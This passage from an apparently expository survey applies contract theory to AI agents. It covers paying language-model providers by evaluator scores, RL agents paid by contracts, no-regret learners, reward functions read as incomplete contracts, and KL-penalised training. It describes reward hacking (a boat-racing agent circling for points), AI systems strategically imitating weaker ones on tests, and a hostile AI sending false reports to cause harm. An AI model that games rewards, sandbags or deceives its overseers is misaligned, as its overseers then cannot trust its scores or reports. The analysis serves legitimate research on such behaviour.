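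She then computes the best contract for this estimated model. To protect against errors in the estimated distributions, she adds a small share of her own profit to each payment, as in Bernasconi and colleagues' method.

The bound on the number of trials is about m¹¹/ε²⁰ when no payment can exceed 1. With three outcomes and ε = 0.1, that is more than 10²⁵ trials. The general method of Zhu and colleagues, which needs neither assumption, has a bound of about half a billion trials in the same case. The new bound is smaller only when there are about ten or more outcomes. These figures leave out constants and logarithms, and a principal might need far fewer trials in practice. The theorem shows that the exponential growth can be avoided, but it doesn't give a firm a usable plan.

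Records of both the agent's actions and their outcomes are far more useful. If the principal knows the list of actions and their costs, the number of records Chen and colleagues need grows only with 1/ε⁴, and they can drop both assumptions.

### When a cap on payments costs little

Chen and colleagues show that if every outcome an action can produce has a probability of at least η, some optimal contract never pays more than 1/η, so a cap on payments at or above that level does no harm.

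Where outcomes can be rarer than that, a cap on payments may be expensive. In one of their examples, the agent can succeed half the time at almost no cost, or always succeed at a cost of 1/4. In extremely rare cases, a success takes a special form, which is much more likely after the costly action. The principal earns about 3/4 by paying a huge sum for that form only, but at most about 1/2 under any contract with a fixed cap. Even under both of their assumptions, the best profit without a cap can be arbitrarily many times larger than the best profit with one.

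Such extreme ratios occur only when the best profit is tiny compared with the value of the top outcome. For any ε between 0 and 1/2,

best profit ≤ 2[log₂(1/ε) × best linear profit + ε].

Linear contracts never pay more than 1, so bounded contracts do at least as well. But the guarantee is weak. If the best contract earns half the value of the top outcome, the formula guarantees only that some linear contract earns about 9 percent of that.

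### Alternating between probing and using the estimate

*Adaptive Incentive Design with Regret Minimization* (Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) studies a planner who learns while steering several agents, such as households whose electricity use she wants to change. She pays or charges each agent a rate per unit of his response. The agent's cost is a polynomial in his response, with coefficients she doesn't know. In one of the paper's simulations, an agent's cost is x + x²/2 and the planner wants a response of 0.5. His marginal cost there is 1.5, so if she knew the coefficients, she could get exactly that response by paying him 1.5 per unit.

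Since she doesn't know the coefficients, the algorithm has her estimate them. When the estimate is too uncertain for the number of rounds so far, she sets rates at random and updates the estimate by least squares. Otherwise, she sets the rate that would be right if the estimate were exact, and leaves the estimate unchanged.

Regret here is the sum of the squared distances between the actual and desired responses. After t rounds it is at most on the order of t^γ log t, where the planner can choose any γ that is at least 2/3 and less than 1. Average regret therefore falls to zero, fastest when γ = 2/3. Most of the regret comes from the random rates, which the planner needs less and less often. Leaving out constants, she would use them in about 14 percent of the first million rounds. In 100 simulated runs with three agents, errors and regret fell at the predicted rates. In another simulation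 with weaker probing, average regret barely fell over the rounds simulated.

The result requires that agents respond immediately and exactly, have costs that curve upward everywhere, and don't affect one another. An agent who realized that his responses would determine his later pay might respond differently. Vasileiou and colleagues also assume that the planner sees each response exactly and that only her record of the rate is noisy, so she faces no hidden action. Their measure of regret doesn't include what she pays.

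### Actions that no earlier scheme made worthwhile

The principal who has paid a 25 percent share and seen only outcomes of 0 and 10 can lose most of her profit by raising the payment for an outcome of 5 from 1.25 to 2, even though she has never had to make that payment. Suppose high effort costs the agent 1, and low effort is free and yields 5 one time in five. Under the old share, each effort level was worth 0.25 to him, and he chose high effort. Under the new payments, low effort is worth 0.40, so he switches, and her profit falls from 3.75 to 0.60. She wouldn't have learned of this risk from a thousand more periods under the old share, because he would never have chosen low effort.

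The last stage of Chen and colleagues' method deals with this problem. The principal tries the contract that looks best in her estimated model. If it earns clearly less than she predicted, the agent must be using a low-cost action missing from the model, so she adds it and computes a new contract. She has to do this at most on the order of m²/ε² times, but only because the two assumptions apply to every action, including those the agent has not yet taken. Antić and Georgiadis make no such assumptions, so their principal rarely finds a new scheme worth offering.

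## Do these schemes work when the agent is an AI system?

The theorems so far assume an agent who wants money, dislikes effort and chooses the action that pays him best. A company that sells language model output fits this description, because it keeps the fee and pays for the computing. A learning program that receives the payment as its reward fits only to the extent that its designers make it behave this way. A language model that has finished training and is only told about a bonus may not fit at all.

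### Paying a company for the quality of its text

A customer who orders text from a provider's best model can't see which model writes it. If she pays by the token, the provider can send some of her requests to a cheaper model and keep the difference. A poor answer doesn't prove that the provider switched models, because even the best model sometimes writes one.

*Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts* (Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen, 2024) proposes paying for quality instead. An automatic evaluator scores each response, and the contract sets a payment for each score. The buyer knows how likely each of the provider's models is to get each score, which she can estimate from past data. She doesn't know what the models cost to run, only an upper limit b on how much the provider could save by using a cheaper one.

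Her contract must make the best model the most profitable choice for any costs within that limit. In the worst case, every other model costs b less than the best one, so the expected pay for using the best model must be at least b higher than for using any other.

Such a contract works like a statistical test of whether the best model wrote the text. Let TP be the probability that the best model's text passes the test, and FP the highest probability that any cheaper model's text does. The test with the lowest FP/TP gives the contract with the lowest expected payment, which is

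b / (1 − FP/TP).

If there is only one cheaper model, the best test has TP/FP = ℓ*, the highest likelihood ratio. The formula is then the earlier one for two effort levels, with b in place of c.

On programming tasks, the code either passes its tests or fails, and for each pass the buyer pays b divided by the difference between the two models' pass rates. If b is 1, and the best model passes 40 percent of the time and the cheaper one 20 percent, she needs to pay 5 per pass, or 2 per task on average. On an easier task with pass rates of 80 and 70 percent, she must pay 10 per pass, or 8 per task on average, because the results are weaker evidence of which model produced them.

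Saig and colleagues found the same pattern in benchmark data for CodeLlama, a family of coding models, when the buyer wants the largest of three sizes. The contract for MBPP, a set of 974 entry-level programming problems, cost more than the one for the harder HumanEval set. When the buyer didn't know the provider's costs, the payments were about 15 percent higher on both.

They also used conversations from the MT-Bench benchmark, in which GPT-4 scored answers by three sizes of Llama 2 from 1 to 10. Among contracts that never pay less for a higher score, the one with the lowest expected payment pays only for the top scores. It costs $4.82 per million tokens, compared with $4.19 if the buyer knows the provider's costs. A buyer who wants to keep the largest single payment low would instead pay nothing for the lowest score, a base rate for the middle scores and extra for the highest. Not knowing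 the provider's costs raises this buyer's largest payment from $6.16 to $6.63, an increase of almost 8 percent, although the paper reports 1.7 percent.

These figures measure what the buyer loses by not knowing the provider's expenses. They don't measure any saving over paying by the token, and they come from calculations, not from contracts with real providers.

The contracts protect the buyer against unknown costs but not against unknown score distributions. For pass/fail tasks this hardly matters, because the pass rate determines the whole distribution and the contract is already linear. With ten possible scores, a contract that pays only for the top score has the same weakness as the bonus for an outcome of 10 in the standing example. The provider might have a cheap model that isn't on the buyer's list but sometimes gets a top score, perhaps because the provider tuned it to what the evaluator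 rewards. A payment proportional to the score would keep Carroll's guarantee against such a model.

### Inspecting before paying

Careful evaluation is expensive, so *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) lets the buyer decide whether to look more closely after seeing a rough, free signal, such as the length of the answer. The contract specifies which signals lead to a paid inspection, what the provider receives if there is no inspection, and what it receives after each possible inspection result.

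The study's first test uses 805 prompts from the AlpacaEval benchmark and a provider that can use GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o Mini or GPT-4o. The signal is whether the answer is longer than 250 characters. An inspection compares the answer with one by GPT-4 Turbo and costs as much as a human judge would. The study assumes that an answer that wins this comparison is worth $2 to the buyer.

Under the best contract, the buyer inspects only short answers. The contract pays $0.47 for a short answer that wins the comparison and $0.03 for any long answer. The provider then uses GPT-4o, and the buyer makes $1.00 on average, 14 percent more than under the best contract without optional inspection. Length is informative here because GPT-4o Mini, the cheapest of the three, tends to write longer answers than GPT-4o.

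The second test uses software repair data for six OpenAI models on 500 bug reports from the SWE-bench benchmark. The buyer wants the best model, GPT-5. She first runs a few tests and may then run a second batch. If tests are cheap, she should run the second batch when the first is a complete success. As tests become more expensive, she should run it only after a complete failure, and eventually not at all. For these data, the best split is 3 tests in the first batch and 17 in the second.

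Inspection can also use up the whole gain from good work. In another of the paper's examples, good work costs the provider 1 and is worth 2 to the buyer. She can recognize it only through an inspection that costs her 1, so paying for both the work and the inspection leaves her with no gain.

She could instead inspect one job in a hundred and pay 100 whenever she finds good work. The provider would still expect to earn 1, and she would keep 0.99. By inspecting even more rarely and paying even more, she can keep an amount as close to 1 as she likes, much as in Mirrlees's example of rare but severe punishments. Saig and colleagues consider this unrealistic. Under one restriction they study, an inspection may never raise the payment, which eliminates the saving in this example.

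Adaptive contracts require the buyer to know more than the 2024 contracts do. She must know the distribution of the signal under each model, the distribution of inspection results after each signal, and the provider's costs. If the signal and the inspection result are independent for any given model, the best contract is easy to compute and rewards at most one signal and one inspection result. In general, even finding a roughly optimal contract is computationally intractable.

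If the buyer could verify directly which model ran, she could avoid the problem by paying only for the model she ordered. But according to a 2025 study by Will Cai and others, which Saig and colleagues cite, verification is hard from the responses alone and may require special hardware.

### Agents that learn from the payments

In reinforcement learning, the agent is a program that learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In 2024, Dima Ivanov and co-authors added a principal, who offers the agent a contract at each step. The agent's reward is its payment minus the cost of its action.

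*Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types* (Tłuczek, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2026) builds on this framework. The principal offers two agents the same share of whatever each produces. The agents differ in skill, which she can't see, and either can refuse. All three learn at the same time, but the principal has to learn much more slowly. Otherwise she would cut the share to zero before the agents had learned to refuse bad offers, and they would then have no reason to accept anything.

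The study uses two simple games. In the Coin Game, the agents move around a grid and earn 1 point for a coin of their own colour and 0.2 for one of the other's. In Gather-Trade-Build, they collect resources, trade them and build houses. The table shows averages over five training runs:

| Contract | Coin Game: total wealth | Coin Game: poorest player | Gather-Trade-Build: total wealth | Gather-Trade-Build: poorest player |
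|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share learned to maximize the principal's own profit | 3.4 | −0.2 | 134.5 | 17.7 |
| Fixed share of two-thirds | 45.5 | 11.2 | 180.7 | 38.3 |
| Share learned with a penalty for inequality | 45.5 | 14.7 | 306.4 | 75.5 |

The principal counts as a player here. The last row uses the most successful penalty in each game. In Gather-Trade-Build, the two stronger penalties produced less total wealth than the fixed share did, and the result of 306.4 varied widely between runs.

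Theory usually assumes that the agent breaks ties in the principal's favor, so she can offer a contract that barely covers his costs and he will still take the action she wants. The collapse in the first row casts doubt on this assumption. Tłuczek and colleagues argue that agents with returns close to zero have little incentive to explore and improve. A principal who trains her agents through their pay therefore has to leave them a clear profit.

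The results provide little evidence about whether linear contracts are best, because the principal can't offer any other kind. The principal and agents also have little conflict over effort, because every action except refusal takes the same effort.

### An agent with a wrong model of its environment

*Contracting with an Agent Under Model Mismatch* (Yılmaz, Villin and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that plans perfectly but with the wrong probabilities. The principal knows the true ones. For each action she might want, she looks for the contract that has the lowest expected payment under the true probabilities and makes the agent prefer that action under its own probabilities. She starts with the last step and works backwards.

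In the standing example, if case (b) is true but the agent believes case (a), the best contract for (b) earns the principal only 1 instead of 4. If she knows what he believes, she can offer him 2.50 for an outcome of 10. He expects high effort to yield 10 half the time, so he chooses high effort. But the outcome is always 5, so she never pays him and earns 5.

Yılmaz and colleagues found the same pattern in 20 random environments with five states, three actions and three steps. When the agent's model was wrong and the principal knew that model, the principal promised more, paid less and earned more than when the agent's model was correct. The agent expected to do better than it did. Part of the principal's extra profit therefore came from exploiting the agent's error, and someone who wants a reliable assistant would have little reason to aim for that.

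If she doesn't know the agent's model, she can infer it from the agent's choices, but not from the outcomes of those choices, which follow the true probabilities. In the running example, if she offered 1.10 for an outcome of 5, an agent who believes case (b) would choose high effort, and one who believes case (a) would choose low effort.

The study's principal started with 300 candidate models, all equally likely. In each of 200 episodes, she drew one at random according to the current probabilities, offered the contract that would be best if that model were correct, and updated the probabilities by Bayes' rule after seeing what the agent did. With three steps per episode, she identified the agent's model. With one step per episode, she sometimes couldn't rule out all the wrong models, because the agent rarely or never visited some situations. When the candidates didn't include the agent's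 model, her estimates never settled on a single one.

None of these experiments includes a principal who ignores the mismatch, so they don't show what that would cost her. They show that small errors in her estimate can noticeably change the contract and her expected profit. However, the study measures her regret as an absolute difference from the optimal value, calculated from the response she predicts. This measure counts overestimates as well as underestimates, so it doesn't measure lost profit.

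She also sees every action and knows what it costs the agent. Yılmaz and colleagues leave hidden actions to future work. Hidden actions would make the inference much harder. In case (a), for example, an outcome of 0 could follow either effort level.

### An agent with low regret

Many learning algorithms gradually favour whatever has worked well instead of working out a best reply. One can often prove that their average regret approaches zero, where regret is how much more the agent would have gained by taking the best single action every time. In *Mechanisms for a No-Regret Agent*, Camara, Hartline and Johnsen (2020) replace the assumption that both sides hold the same beliefs with a stricter version of this property.

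For a principal who pays a fixed share, the main difference is that a tie between the agent's choices can now reduce her profit. Under the 25 percent share in the standing example, both effort levels are worth 0.25 to the agent. He can choose low effort every time without regret, which would cut her profit from 3.75 to 0.75.

Suppose the agent's average regret is at most 0.1 per period. If his share α is above 25 percent, his payoff is 4α − 1 lower in each period he chooses low effort, so he can choose it in at most a fraction 0.1/(4α − 1) of periods. The principal then does best by setting α at about 37 percent, which guarantees her 2.63.

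Carroll's guarantee for unknown actions is much less sensitive to the agent's regret. It depends only on the agent earning at least as much as the known action would bring him. An average regret of 0.1 lowers this amount by 0.1, as if high effort cost him 0.1 more, and reduces the guarantee of the 44.7 percent share from 1.53 to 1.40. A slightly larger share would guarantee 1.41. In this respect, the contract designed for unknown actions suits a learning agent better than the one designed for known means.

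Camara and colleagues study a wider class of problems, with persuasion as their running example. In each period, the principal sets a policy, the agent responds, and both then learn the state of the world. She forecasts the state from its history and picks the policy with the best worst case among all responses that are within ε of the agent's optimum. Her own regret is then at most on the order of

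ε + (1/ε)(agent's regret + forecast error),

plus a small term for rounding the forecasts. As with the share above, a wider safety margin costs her more directly but leaves less room for the agent's mistakes. If the agent has no private information, the forecast error shrinks with the fourth root of the number of periods, so it takes 10,000 periods to reduce it to a tenth.

The bound is weaker when the agent has private information. An agent who can tell in advance when an action will succeed easily does better than any fixed action, so he can waste many opportunities and still have no regret. Camara and colleagues therefore compare him with the best he could do given the information his behaviour reveals. If the principal doesn't know what the agent knows, part of her regret may never disappear.

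Their mechanism doesn't carry over directly to hidden effort. In a contract problem, the state would have to include what each effort level would have produced. A principal who learned the state after every period could often tell which effort level the agent had chosen.

A principal might also try to exploit the way the agent learns. She could pay a 50 percent share for 100 periods and then nothing. An agent who chooses the effort level with the better average payoff so far would continue with high effort for about 100 more periods. In the running example she gains nothing by this, because her average profit over the 200 periods is 3.75, the same as under a constant 25 percent share if he works throughout. But Mark Braverman and others showed in 2018 that a seller can take the entire surplus from a buyer who learns in this naive way, and that the buyer sometimes pays more than the goods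 are worth to him.

### Do the premises hold for a learning agent or a language model?

The theorems assume that the agent values payment. A program in training does, because the payment is its reward. Once training ends, a new contract can affect the program's behaviour only if the contract is one of its inputs, as the share is in Tłuczek and colleagues' games. A language model used without further training has no reward to earn, so a promised bonus is only more text in its input.

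For these schemes to work, the agent must also bear the cost of its actions. In the learning experiments, the cost is a number the researchers subtract from the reward. When a language model does a real task, its operator pays for the computing, so the model saves nothing by doing less. If it stops early or skips a check, the reason is more likely a habit from training than a cost to itself, and the principal can't price that habit as she can price a worker's time.

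In Carroll's model, an AI system's preference for an action for its own sake counts as a private benefit, which lowers the principal's guarantee. A principal who can't bound these benefits has no basis for the guarantee. Tian (2026), in *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, goes further by treating the system's objective as private information that may change over time.

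Under a linear contract, the agent needs to know only the average outcome of each action, but a learning program can estimate these averages only for actions it has tried. If it never tries the productive action the principal has in mind, the unknown-actions guarantee fails. This is another reason to pay a learner generously at first.

The agent does not have to choose an exact best reply, as long as the principal allows for its regret. However, policy-gradient methods such as the one Tłuczek and colleagues use generally come with no bound on regret, so the principal would have to estimate it from the agent's behaviour.

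The principal needs reliable knowledge of at least some of the actions available to the system, and tests may not provide it. Tian points out that a capable AI system can imitate a weaker one, so a low score may be strategic. But unlike an employer, the principal can often remove some of the unknown actions by denying the system access to tools, accounts or computing. Tian's theory also uses the prospect of wider permissions as an incentive, but a system that doesn't value permissions won't respond to them any more than to money.

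### How strongly do AI agents respond to incentives?

Language models respond to payoffs in games. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Kirshner and others in which models played both principal and agent. As principals, the models preferred enforceable incentive contracts to trust-based arrangements, and more deliberation brought their behaviour closer to what theory predicts. But a model can choose high effort in a game just by naming it, so that choice doesn't show whether a bonus would make the model take more care over an actual task.

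In *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, Su (2026) proposes measuring the incentive elasticity of a lever, such as a bonus or a computing budget. This is the percentage change in the principal's return per unit of cost divided by the percentage change in the lever. To estimate it, Su would change one lever on randomly chosen tasks, keep the other levers fixed, and run the experiment for at least one full performance-review cycle.

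Su has estimated elasticities only in a simulation, with an agent programmed to maximize a given utility function. Raising the bonus rate by half increased the return by 1.7 percent, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Reducing the agent's permissions to the lowest working level cut the return by 75 percent. A bonus for unverified claims of success barely changed the success rate, because the simulated agent claimed success either way. These figures follow from the assumptions built into the agent and do not show how real models respond.

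The study also includes an experiment with two real models on 60 tasks, such as scheduling meetings and answering questions about documents. In half of the 240 runs, the prompt said that the model's bonus and continued employment depended on success. With the smaller model, the success rate was 87 percent with this prompt and 90 percent without it (p = 0.62). Other runs used a larger model with a bigger token budget for high-value tasks and allowed a second attempt, with feedback, at any failed task. With a neutral prompt, success rose from 90 to 100 percent (p = 0.032), and the price-weighted cost was 4.8 times as high.

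The comparison of the two prompts is weak evidence that mentioning a bonus does little. Scores were perfect with both prompts on three of the four types of task, so only the 15 scheduling tasks could have shown an improvement. The effect could still be several percentage points in either direction.

Su presents the other result as evidence that allocating resources works when words alone do not. The result shows that better resources improve performance, but not that the model responded to an incentive. A larger model with a second attempt would succeed more often even if neither the larger model nor the extra attempt depended on anything the agent had done. By Su's own criteria, an incentive must depend on verified results and affect the agent's decision.

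The proposed elasticity has the same weakness. Since it measures the principal's return, it can be large for a lever that only makes the agent more capable. The theorems require a narrower measurement that varies only the reward for verified results and keeps the model, its token budget and the number of attempts fixed. It would record whether the model does more of the work that takes effort, such as checking its results. Su didn't pay the models anything, and it isn't clear what would count as paying them.

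## Can the reward function of a trained agent be designed as a robust contract?

A reward function scores what a program does during training, much as a contract sets a worker's payment for each outcome. The comparison helps explain why programs exploit badly specified rewards. Carroll's theorem on linear contracts doesn't apply to reward functions, however, because the designer gives up nothing when she grants reward. Actions she did not foresee are still a danger, as they are with contracts. She can limit this danger by penalizing the program for departing from its earlier behaviour, but this works only if that behaviour rarely included those actions.

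### Rewards with missing terms

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a reward function with an incomplete contract, one that doesn't cover every situation. People who draft contracts can't think of everything, don't find it worthwhile to write down all they do think of, and leave out terms that a court couldn't verify. Similarly, reward designers overlook side effects, have limited engineering time, and have goals that they can't yet express in a form a program can learn from. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore treat errors in rewards as routine. In one of their examples, OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game, using the game's points as the reward. The program learned to circle around targets that earned points and never finished the race.

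They also apply Holmström and Milgrom's 1991 result about jobs with several tasks. A school may do better to pay teachers a fixed salary than a bonus for test scores, because a bonus would draw effort away from teaching that tests don't measure. Similarly, a strong reward for speed could make a self-driving car less considerate of other drivers, since consideration is hard to score.

Law and custom also fill gaps in people's contracts. A worker paid for each box she carries across a room will walk around a vase in her path, even if her contract doesn't mention vases, because she expects to pay for the damage or lose her good name if she breaks it. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no incentive to avoid the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution must draw on such outside norms. A fixed rule against disturbing the room wouldn't be enough, because breaking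 the vase might be justified if the boxes held medical equipment that injured people urgently needed.

### What changes when reward is free

Human agents have their own goals, while a program gets its goals from its designer. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call this a seemingly critical difference, but they argue that a conflict of interest still arises when the stated reward differs from what the designer wants. Even so, because of this difference, many of the assumptions behind the theorems about payments do not hold for programs.

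In Carroll's unknown-actions model, the principal has to weigh the agent's incentive against the money she gives up. The designer of a trained agent gives up no money by rewarding it, so if she can measure the outcome she cares about, she can use its full value as the reward. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare this to selling the firm to the agent, except that nobody has to pay for the firm.

The size of the agent's share doesn't matter either if the program bears no cost of effort. In the standing example, high effort gives such a program a higher expected reward at a 1 percent share (0.05 instead of 0.01), just as it does at 44.7 percent. In general, multiplying the reward by any positive number doesn't change the best policy, where a policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action. The multiplier may still affect how quickly a particular algorithm learns.

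Limited liability has no counterpart either, because a designer can give negative rewards as easily as positive ones. If every training run has the same length, adding a constant to the reward at each step does not change which policy is best, so a reward of zero has no special meaning.

Carroll's theorem therefore solves the problem of how much of the outcome to give the agent, which the designer of a reward function doesn't face. Like Carroll's principal, the designer doesn't fully know what the agent might do, but unforeseen actions harm her in a different way. Carroll's principal sees the true outcome and is hurt when an unforeseen action produces little but takes the agent less effort. The designer often sees only a score that stands in for the outcome, so she is hurt by unforeseen actions that score well but are worth little. A linear reward doesn't protect against this. If circling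 earns the boat more points than racing, it also earns more reward at any positive share of those points.

### A penalty for leaving the reference policy

Developers of language models usually start from a reference policy π_ref, such as the model before this stage of training, and penalize departures from it. The new policy π maximizes

E_π[r] − β Σ π(y) ln[π(y)/π_ref(y)],

where r(y) is the reward for response y. The sum is the relative entropy of the new policy with respect to the reference, which machine-learning researchers call the KL divergence, and β sets the weight of the penalty.

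To find the best policy, define

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β).

Solving for the reward gives r(y) = β ln[π*(y)/π_ref(y)] + β ln Z. Substituting this into the objective gives β ln Z minus β times the relative entropy of π with respect to π*. Only the second term depends on π, and it is zero when π = π*, so π* is the best policy.

π* has the same form as a maximum-entropy distribution with reference weights, m_i exp(−A − Bx_i). Among all policies with the same average reward, π* has the smallest relative entropy to the reference. If the reference gives every response the same probability, π* also has the largest Shannon entropy for that average reward. Hansen's cautious investor tilts a reference distribution in the same way, but towards bad outcomes rather than well-rewarded ones.

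The penalty acts as a cost of effort, so the size of the reward matters again. Doubling the reward has the same effect as halving β. As β becomes very large, the program keeps its reference behaviour, like the teacher on a fixed salary. Unlike an employer, the designer knows this cost because she sets it. For example, if the program always gives a response that has a reference probability of 0.01, the penalty is β ln 100, or about 4.6β.

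Suppose all ordinary responses get the same score, and an unforeseen response that is no better gets 5 points more by mistake. If its reference probability is 0.01 and β = 1, its weight is 0.01 × e⁵ = 1.48, compared with 0.99 for all the other responses together. The program therefore chooses it 60 percent of the time. Raising β to 2 reduces this to 11 percent:

| β | Chosen if the reference probability is 1% | Chosen if the reference probability is 0.01% |
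|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.6% | 69% |
| 1 | 60% | 1.5% |
| 2 | 11% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 2.7% | 0.03% |

More generally, if rewards differ by at most B, the odds that the program gives a response from any given group rise by a factor of at most exp(B/β). The designer can rely on this limit without listing the responses in the group, which makes it somewhat like Carroll's guarantee. But she needs to know that the group's total reference probability is small, and a response that is rare overall may be common in some situations.

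The reference policy can also supply some of the implied terms missing from the reward. A robot that almost never broke things before training will seldom break the vase to save a second. But it will be just as unlikely to do so when the boxes hold urgent medical equipment, unless its reference behaviour already allows for emergencies.

The penalty is the same whether a high score is a mistake or reflects a real improvement. If the unforeseen response in the example really were 5 points better, the program would choose it only 11 percent of the time at β = 2. If the designer doesn't know whether the response is worth 5 points more or 5 points less than the others, she minimizes her largest regret by having the program choose it half the time. That requires a β of about 1.09 if the response's reference probability is 1 percent, but 0.54 if it is 0.01 percent, so no single value suits both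 cases.

### Which errors in the reward the penalty covers

The KL penalty might seem to protect against errors in the reward already, because entropy is mathematically linked to worst cases. *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) extends earlier work on this link, including Grünwald and Dawid's, to reinforcement learning. It studies a training method in which the program maximizes its reward plus the entropy of its choices, which is equivalent to using a KL penalty with a uniform reference.

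They prove that this method also maximizes the program's worst-case reward over a certain set of reward functions. For a single choice from a finite list of actions, the set contains every true reward r̃ for which

ln Σ exp[r(a) − r̃(a)] ≤ ε,

where r is the stated reward and ε sets the size of the set. The lowest average reward that a policy can get over this set is its average stated reward plus its entropy, minus ε. The published theorem leaves out the −ε, but this doesn't affect which policy is best.

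One of their examples has two actions with stated rewards of 2 and 1. If ε = ln 2, the set is just large enough to include the stated rewards. The best policy takes the first action 73 percent of the time and guarantees 1.62, whereas always taking the first action guarantees only 1.31. In the worst case for the best policy, both actions are worth 1.62, which is less than the stated reward for the first and more than the stated reward for the second.

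For a single choice, the set doesn't allow any action to be worth less than its stated reward by more than ε. It therefore excludes a large error about one action unless ε is large, and raising ε lowers the guarantee by the same amount. When a task has several steps, the limit applies to the average over the situations the program visits, so the set can include larger errors in situations the program seldom reaches.

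Eysenbach and Levine tested this on four simulated control tasks by evaluating each policy on its own worst-case reward, r − ln π. Only the maximum-entropy method did well. But that method maximizes the average of this worst-case reward, so the test mainly confirms that the training worked. In other experiments, they changed the environment instead of the reward. A simulated robot arm trained with the entropy term learned several routes for pushing a puck, so it often got around a new obstacle that blocked the standard policy. They found that robustness required a fairly large weight on entropy.

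*Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (2022) extends the analysis to KL penalties with any reference policy. For a single choice, the average reward minus the penalty equals the lowest average reward over all r̃ that satisfy

Σ π_ref(y) exp{[r(y) − r̃(y)]/β} ≤ 1.

This set includes the stated reward. But if one response is worth less than its score, at least one other must be worth more than its score to keep the sum at or below 1. In the worked example with β = 2, the set covers the 5-point error only if the other responses are worth at least 0.24 more than their scores on average, weighted by their reference probabilities. At β = 1, the set covers no error above 4.6 points on that response, whatever the others are worth.

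The set therefore excludes every reward function whose only errors are scores that are too high, which is the kind of error that programs exploit. In the example, the objective implies an improvement of at least 0.91 points over an ordinary response at β = 1 and 0.21 points at β = 2, but the real improvement is zero in both cases. The penalty still makes the program choose the overrated response less often, but the worst-case theorem doesn't cover this case.

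### Choosing the reward for a penalized program

The penalty can also keep the program too close to a biased reference, even when the scores are correct. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats the choice of reward as a Stackelberg game, in which the designer first commits to rewards between 0 and B and the language model then responds with the policy π* derived above. The designer judges the result by how useful the model's responses are to the user, not by the rewards.

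In their example, the reference model gives a politically slanted answer 90 percent of the time and a neutral one 10 percent of the time. The slanted answer is worth 1 to the user and the neutral one is worth 2. If the designer uses these values as rewards and β = 1, the trained model gives the neutral answer only 23 percent of the time, and the user gets 1.23 on average. With rewards of 0 and 3, it gives the neutral answer 69 percent of the time, and the user gets 1.69 on average.

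The best reward function has a threshold. It gives the maximum B to every response worth more than the threshold and 0 to every response worth less. To see why, let U be the user's average utility and u(y) the value of response y. Raising the reward of y slightly changes U at the rate

π*(y)[u(y) − U]/β.

The designer therefore gains by raising the reward of every response better than the current average and lowering the reward of every worse one, until each reward reaches its limit. The threshold between raised and lowered rewards is the average utility of the resulting policy.

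Innes's live-or-die contract also sets payments at their limits, but it has to leave the principal enough of the outcome. The designer of a reward function gives up nothing, and B is only a safeguard against pushing the model too far from its reference. Wang and colleagues compare the limits on the reward with limited liability. The comparison is loose because only the difference between the limits matters, so rewards of −1.5 and 1.5 would have the same effect as rewards of 0 and 3.

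Their theorem assumes that the designer knows what each response is worth to the user, so it gives no worst-case guarantee against errors in those values. The cap still limits the damage from such errors. In the earlier worked example, a threshold reward with B = 3 and β = 1 would reduce the use of the overrated response from 60 to 17 percent. But a small scoring error could give the full reward to a response that belongs just below the threshold.

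To apply the method, Wang and colleagues use a learned reward model as a stand-in for the user's utility. They estimate the threshold from about ten candidates and replace the sudden jump with a smooth curve. Their tests leave the language model's parameters unchanged and use the reward to choose among possible next words as it writes. The table shows average scores for one such method on two sets of prompts:

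| Model and prompts | No reward | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, HH-RLHF | 2.76 | 3.23 | 3.33 |
| Qwen3-8B, SHP | 2.95 | 3.26 | 3.40 |
| Llama3-8B, HH-RLHF | −0.24 | 1.87 | 2.04 |
| Llama3-8B, SHP | 1.62 | 2.97 | 3.29 |

The same reward model both guided the writing and scored the results, so these gains could partly reflect its errors. In a separate comparison by GPT-4, responses written with the shaped reward were rated at least as good as those written with the original one 67 percent of the time, on average across the tests. This figure counts ties as successes, so two equally good methods would both score above 50 percent.

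Wang and colleagues also scored some responses with a reward model that hadn't been used to produce them. The shaped reward still did better in all three pairings, but in one the score rose only from −4.58 to −4.52. The two reward models in that pairing ranked responses differently in 40 percent of comparisons. Adding random noise to the reward barely affected the results, but that is a milder test than adding a consistent error that the program can exploit.

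Their clearest evidence that a cap prevents exploitation comes from an experiment with the original reward. As they increased its strength, 1/β, the average score rose, but GPT-4 eventually rated fewer than 40 percent of the answers as at least as good as those written without any reward. Limiting the reward to 2 points per token lowered the scores but prevented this decline in quality.

### Limiting an AI whose aims are unknown

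A designer who doesn't trust the AI's aims can instead limit how much its advice affects her decisions. In *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025), she decides which patients should get a risky treatment. Treating a patient is worth 1 if the patient needs it and −1 if not, and leaving a patient untreated is worth 0.

She knows from past data what share of patients needs the treatment. She doesn't know how another attribute of the patients relates to that need, but she can give the AI that attribute and ask it to report the relationship. The AI's goal is either to help her or to do as much harm as possible. Its report can be false, but it must be consistent with the share she already knows.

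Suppose 25 percent of patients need treatment, so without advice she would treat nobody. If the attribute singles out 1 percent of patients, a helpful AI can improve her result by at most 0.01 per patient, and a hostile one can lower it by at most that much. The hostile AI can't persuade her to treat the other 99 percent, because she would do so only if at least half of them needed treatment, which contradicts her data. She can let the AI influence a larger share, up to 25 percent, but each increase raises the best case and lowers the worst case by the same amount. If she puts more than half the weight on the worst case, she should therefore tell the AI nothing.

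If 40 percent need treatment, a hostile AI has more room to lie. Given an attribute that divides patients into groups of 40 and 60 percent, it can claim that two-thirds of the larger group need treatment when in fact none do. The best choice then has an intermediate option:

| Share of patients the attribute singles out | Worst case | Best case | Best if the weight on the worst case is |
|---|---|---|---|
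| None | 0 | 0 | above 1/2 |
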